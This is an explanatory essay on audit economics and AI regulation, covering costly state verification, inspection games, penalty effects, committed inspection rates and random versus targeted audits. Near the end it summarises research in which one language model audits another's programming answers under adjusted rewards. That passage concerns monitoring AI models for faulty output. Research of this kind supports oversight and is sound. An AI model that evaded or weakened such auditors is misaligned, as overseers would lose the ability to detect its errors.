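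Customers can sometimes learn about a vendor from its lack of an audit. If a good vendor could prove its quality with a $2,000 audit, a vendor that has not had one probably expects to fail. But a weak vendor can avoid this suspicion by hiring a lenient auditor, and customers who cannot tell that the auditor was lenient will treat the certificate like any other.

Insurers have more reason to check the quality of an audit, because they pay when an insured tool leads to a successful claim. If a thorough audit reduced expected claims by $10,000 a year, an insurer could offer a discount worth several times a modest audit fee. But to set the discount, the insurer would need to know how much audits reduce claims, and new kinds of software have little claims history. Large customers can act more directly by refusing to sign a contract unless the vendor agrees to an audit by someone the customer chooses.

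### Which claims a regulator should check

The economist Robert Townsend developed a theory, called costly state verification, of when it is worth paying to check what someone reports. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) describes two people, only one of whom can see how much a project has earned. The other can find out only through an expensive audit.

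Suppose an investor funds a business and the owner reports the profit. If the owner could pay the investor less by reporting a lower profit, and nobody checked, the owner would always report the lowest profit allowed. The payment therefore has to be a fixed amount unless an audit proves that the profit was low. This arrangement is an ordinary loan, in which the lender examines the accounts only after the borrower defaults. Insurers do something similar when they investigate only customers who file a claim.

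Regulators should first check the claims that save companies the most money. In New York, an employer saves the most by deciding that the law does not cover its software. The city reviewed only published audits, so it did not check these decisions.

The comparison with loans is imperfect, because few borrowers default but most employers may consider themselves exempt. Checking every employer that does would be too expensive. Townsend also shows that random checks can work better than a fixed rule about which reports to verify. If the penalty for lying is large enough, a modest chance of an audit can keep people honest, so the regulator pays for far fewer audits.

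### The inspection game

How often a regulator should check companies depends on how they respond, which in turn depends on how often it checks. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this situation in which each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

Suppose compliance costs a firm $20,000 and a violation carries a $200,000 penalty. An inspection costs the regulator $5,000, and catching a violator is worth $50,000 to the regulator.

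| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Firm loses $20,000, regulator loses $5,000 | Firm loses $200,000, regulator gains $45,000 |
| Regulator does not inspect | Firm loses $20,000, regulator loses nothing | Neither pays anything |

The only stable outcome is for both the regulator and the firm to be unpredictable. If the regulator always inspected, the firm would comply and the inspections would waste money. If the regulator then stopped inspecting, the firm would violate the rules, and the regulator would want to start inspecting again.

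The inspection rate settles where the firm does equally well by complying or violating. Its expected penalty then equals the cost of compliance:

inspection rate × $200,000 = $20,000, so the inspection rate is 10%

The violation rate settles where the regulator does equally well by inspecting or staying away:

violation rate × $50,000 = $5,000, so the violation rate is 10%

Among 1,000 such firms, the regulator would inspect 100 and catch about 10 of the 100 violators. The inspections would cost $500,000, which equals the value the regulator places on catching those 10.

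If an inspection cost $10,000, the inspection rate would stay at 10%, but the violation rate would double to 20% because the regulator would need to find violators twice as often to justify the higher cost. In this model, cheaper audits reduce violations even if the regulator does not carry out more of them.

### Do higher penalties reduce violations?

In this game, raising the penalty reduces inspections but not violations. If the penalty doubles to $400,000, an inspection rate of 5% is enough to balance the firm's costs, so the regulator inspects half as often. The violation rate stays at 10% because it depends only on what inspections cost the regulator and how much it gains from catching a violation. The political scientist George Tsebelis applied this reasoning to criminals and the police in his 1990 article *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

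Many field studies have failed to find that higher punishments reduce crime. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, says the way inspectors respond to higher punishments could explain why. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses the term "strategic incentive effect" to mean that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

Other economists dispute the result. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* applies the same model to tax evasion and calls the conclusion misleading. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game using empirical findings and found that harsher punishment may affect offending after all.

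A higher penalty can reduce violations if it makes each catch more valuable to the regulator. In the example, a catch was worth a quarter of the penalty. If that share stays the same when the penalty doubles, each catch becomes worth $100,000 and the violation rate falls to 5%. The value of a catch could rise with the penalty if the regulator keeps part of the fines or gets more public credit for large ones.

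The result also assumes that each side predicts the other's behaviour very well. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, found in laboratory experiments that punishment did deter people, which they attribute to the limits of people's strategic reasoning. A large company with lawyers who follow the regulator's habits may reason further ahead than those participants, but the claim that penalties have no effect is still too strong. The model is more useful as a warning that a legislature can undo the benefit of higher fines by cutting the inspection budget.

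### Committing to inspections in advance

A regulator can avoid the problem by announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this inspector leadership. Suppose the regulator in the example promises to inspect a random 11% of firms. A violator's expected penalty is then $22,000, more than the $20,000 cost of compliance, so every firm complies. The regulator's average spending rises from $500 to $550 per firm, and the violation rate falls from 10% to zero.

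Under this arrangement, a higher penalty reduces what the regulator has to spend on inspections. If the penalty doubles to $400,000, the regulator can keep all firms compliant by promising to inspect just over 5% of them, at about half the original cost.

A regulator's promise to inspect at a set rate is hard to keep, because every inspection of a compliant firm looks like a waste. A new government might see years of clean results and cut the programme, and violations would then return. Companies are more likely to believe the promise if a law sets a minimum number of inspections and the regulator publishes how many it has done. The regulator can announce the rate without revealing which firms it will visit, when it will visit them or which test cases it will use.

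Timing matters too. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel (2014) studied an inspector with fewer inspections than time periods, facing a firm that can count the visits. Suppose the regulator has one inspection a year for each firm. A violation saves the firm $20,000 in any month, while getting caught costs it $180,000 more than complying would have. In the simplest version of the model, where the regulator loses whatever the firm gains, the best chance of inspecting in a given month is:

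1 / (months left + 9)

The 9 is the ratio of $180,000 to $20,000. If the regulator has not yet used its inspection, the chance that it does so in a given month rises from 1 in 21 in January to 1 in 11 in November. The regulator still has the inspection in December 48% of the time, and uses it then.

The regulator delays the inspection because the threat of inspection ends once the visit is over. A firm that passed in March can break the rules until the end of the year without risking another inspection. Compulsory yearly audits can have the same weakness. A regulator with many firms can avoid it by drawing names at random from the full list every month, so that a firm inspected in March might be drawn again in April.

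Von Stengel also proved that the best schedule does not depend on how many of the firm's past violations went undetected. This makes the schedule practical, since regulators rarely know about violations they have missed.

### Random and targeted checks

The examples so far assume that an inspection always reveals a violation. Real auditors check only part of a system and overlook some faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers a company with 20 controls, meaning safeguards or procedures that are supposed to prevent harm. An auditor picks eight at random and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control it checks. The chance of catching a particular fault is:

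8 / 20 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32%

Over three audits, the chance rises to 1 − 0.68³, or 69%. This assumes that the auditor draws a new random sample of eight controls each time and that its misses are independent. If it checked the same eight controls in every audit, the chance would level off at about 40%, because it would never find a fault in the other 12.

The regulator also has to inspect more firms when audits are imperfect. In the earlier game, a 10% inspection rate was enough to balance the firm's costs. If each inspection has only a 32% chance of finding the violation, the rate has to rise to 31%.

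Targeting can make up for some of this. Suppose experience shows that most faults occur in eight of the 20 controls. The auditor could check six of those eight and two of the other 12, chosen at random within each group. The chance of catching a fault would rise to 60% in a high-risk control and fall to 13% in any other. This is a good trade if the risk ratings are right. The auditor should still check some low-risk controls, because a company could neglect controls it knew were exempt, and because the auditor would otherwise never find out that a low rating was wrong.

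The book recommends making each check more accurate and aiming checks at the most likely faults before hiring more auditors. Automated tests can help with accuracy because they cost very little to repeat, but a test that misses a fault once will probably miss it again.

### Recent research on optimal auditing

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) worked out how a regulator should divide its audits among different types of claim. Their example is a US benefits programme open only to people with less than $2,000 in assets, where auditing every applicant would cost too much. The regulator announces the chance of an audit for each type of claim, and applicants then decide whether to lie.

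Under one method, the regulator checks a claim more often if lying about it would bring a larger gain. Suppose a company can save $20,000 by falsely claiming an exemption or $10,000 by falsely claiming that its tool is low-risk, and the penalty for either lie is $100,000. Auditing 20% of the exemption claims and 10% of the low-risk claims would remove the expected gain from both lies. If the regulator audited 15% of each, companies would lie about exemptions, and the regulator would audit more low-risk claims than necessary.

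Das and colleagues prove that when the regulator commits to its audit rates, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help it. They also find that, under certain assumptions, a regulator gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before choosing its rates. These results are mathematical and assume that applicants know the rates and respond in their own best interest.

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, studied the AI-specific duty to remove the influence of deleted personal data from a trained model. People in the EU can ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on it may retain its influence. Removing that influence can make the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly. In the paper, an auditor runs several statistical tests on the model and declares a violation if it fails any of them.

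Lin and colleagues prove that an auditor gets better value by disclosing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret. The company will adjust to the disclosed level, and the auditor can choose that level with this in mind. They also find that the auditor can sometimes inspect less as deletion requests increase, because the company does a worse job when it has more data to remove, and its failures become easier to detect.

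They then ran simulations using real data. Disclosed auditing improved the auditor's result by up to 2,549% over an existing method and the company's by up to 75%. The first figure is the best case, and no regulator took part, so it is weak evidence of what a real regulator would gain.

### Rewarding vigilant AI auditors

The same reasoning can apply when AI models take the roles of both firm and inspector. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve programming problems and another to audit its answers. They describe the same difficulty as in the inspection game: stronger penalties make the solver more careful, but the auditor then finds fewer mistakes and has less incentive to check.

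In their basic model, the solver's rate of good behaviour settles at:

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

With the earlier figures of $50,000 for a catch, $5,000 for an audit and no penalty for false alarms, the rate of good work is 90%, which matches the 10% violation rate in the inspection game. If the auditor also loses $10,000 whenever it audits good work, the rate falls to 75%. Punishing inspectors for visits that find nothing makes violations more common because inspectors become reluctant to look. But an auditor that is never penalized for false alarms may accuse too many honest firms, so the person setting the rewards has to weigh missed violations against false accusations.

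Agarwal and colleagues used a separate program that monitored the two models' behavior and kept adjusting each model's reward. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this cut made-up or incorrect code by up to 52% compared with the best alternative they tried. On a separate programming test, the reduction was 32% compared with a simple fixed reward. Programming answers are easy to check, so the method may work less well where even a careful auditor cannot tell which answer is right.

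### Alternatives when monitoring is expensive

In the inspection game, a regulator stops inspecting altogether if an inspection costs more than catching a violation is worth, and every firm then breaks the rules. Lawmakers can then rely on other methods, which shift detection to someone else or to an earlier stage.

| Method | Who looks for the problem | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
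| Audit | Auditor or regulator | A test can reveal the harm | Each check costs money |
| Liability | People who suffer harm | Victims can recognise the harm and prove its cause | Many victims never learn what happened |
| Disclosure | Customers, applicants and journalists | Readers understand the information and can go elsewhere | Publication alone may change nothing |
| Licensing | Regulator, before the product is used | There are few products and a failure would be severe | Approval is slow, and the product may change later |

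Liability costs the regulator little, because injured people bring the cases themselves. It suits harms that victims notice, such as injuries from a medical device, but it suits biased hiring software less well, because a rejected applicant cannot see a gap in selection rates. If a faulty tool costs 10,000 people $200 each, the total harm is $2 million, but few of them would hire a lawyer unless they could sue as a group. A start-up with $500,000 in assets also has little reason to care whether damages would be $1 million or $10 million, because it could not pay either amount.

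Disclosure can make liability more effective. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, that require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit them from using it to discriminate. A regulator can check for a missing notice much more cheaply than it can measure bias, and applicants who receive a notice know that AI was involved. They still need figures for whole groups to prove a pattern of discrimination, and an audit could supply these, so disclosure complements audits more than it replaces them.

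Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, so the regulator can refuse approval until the evidence is clear. The regulator can also detect an unlicensed product more easily than a biased one. But it has to examine every product, including the many that would have caused no harm, and keep checking whether licensed products have changed.

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine systems of audit and approval, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where risks were severe, claims were expensive to verify and a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies collect evidence alongside the plants' own staff and then judge it themselves. The comparison shows how these systems differ but does not measure how well they work. Some of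 its measures are crude, such as using the number of news search results to represent public concern.

Stein and colleagues recommend that governments run the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could run black-box tests and review companies' management and security, under public oversight. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this, which is feasible when there are only a handful of frontier developers to oversee. Reviewing every hiring tool this way would take far more staff, so random audits backed by liability are more realistic for those tools.
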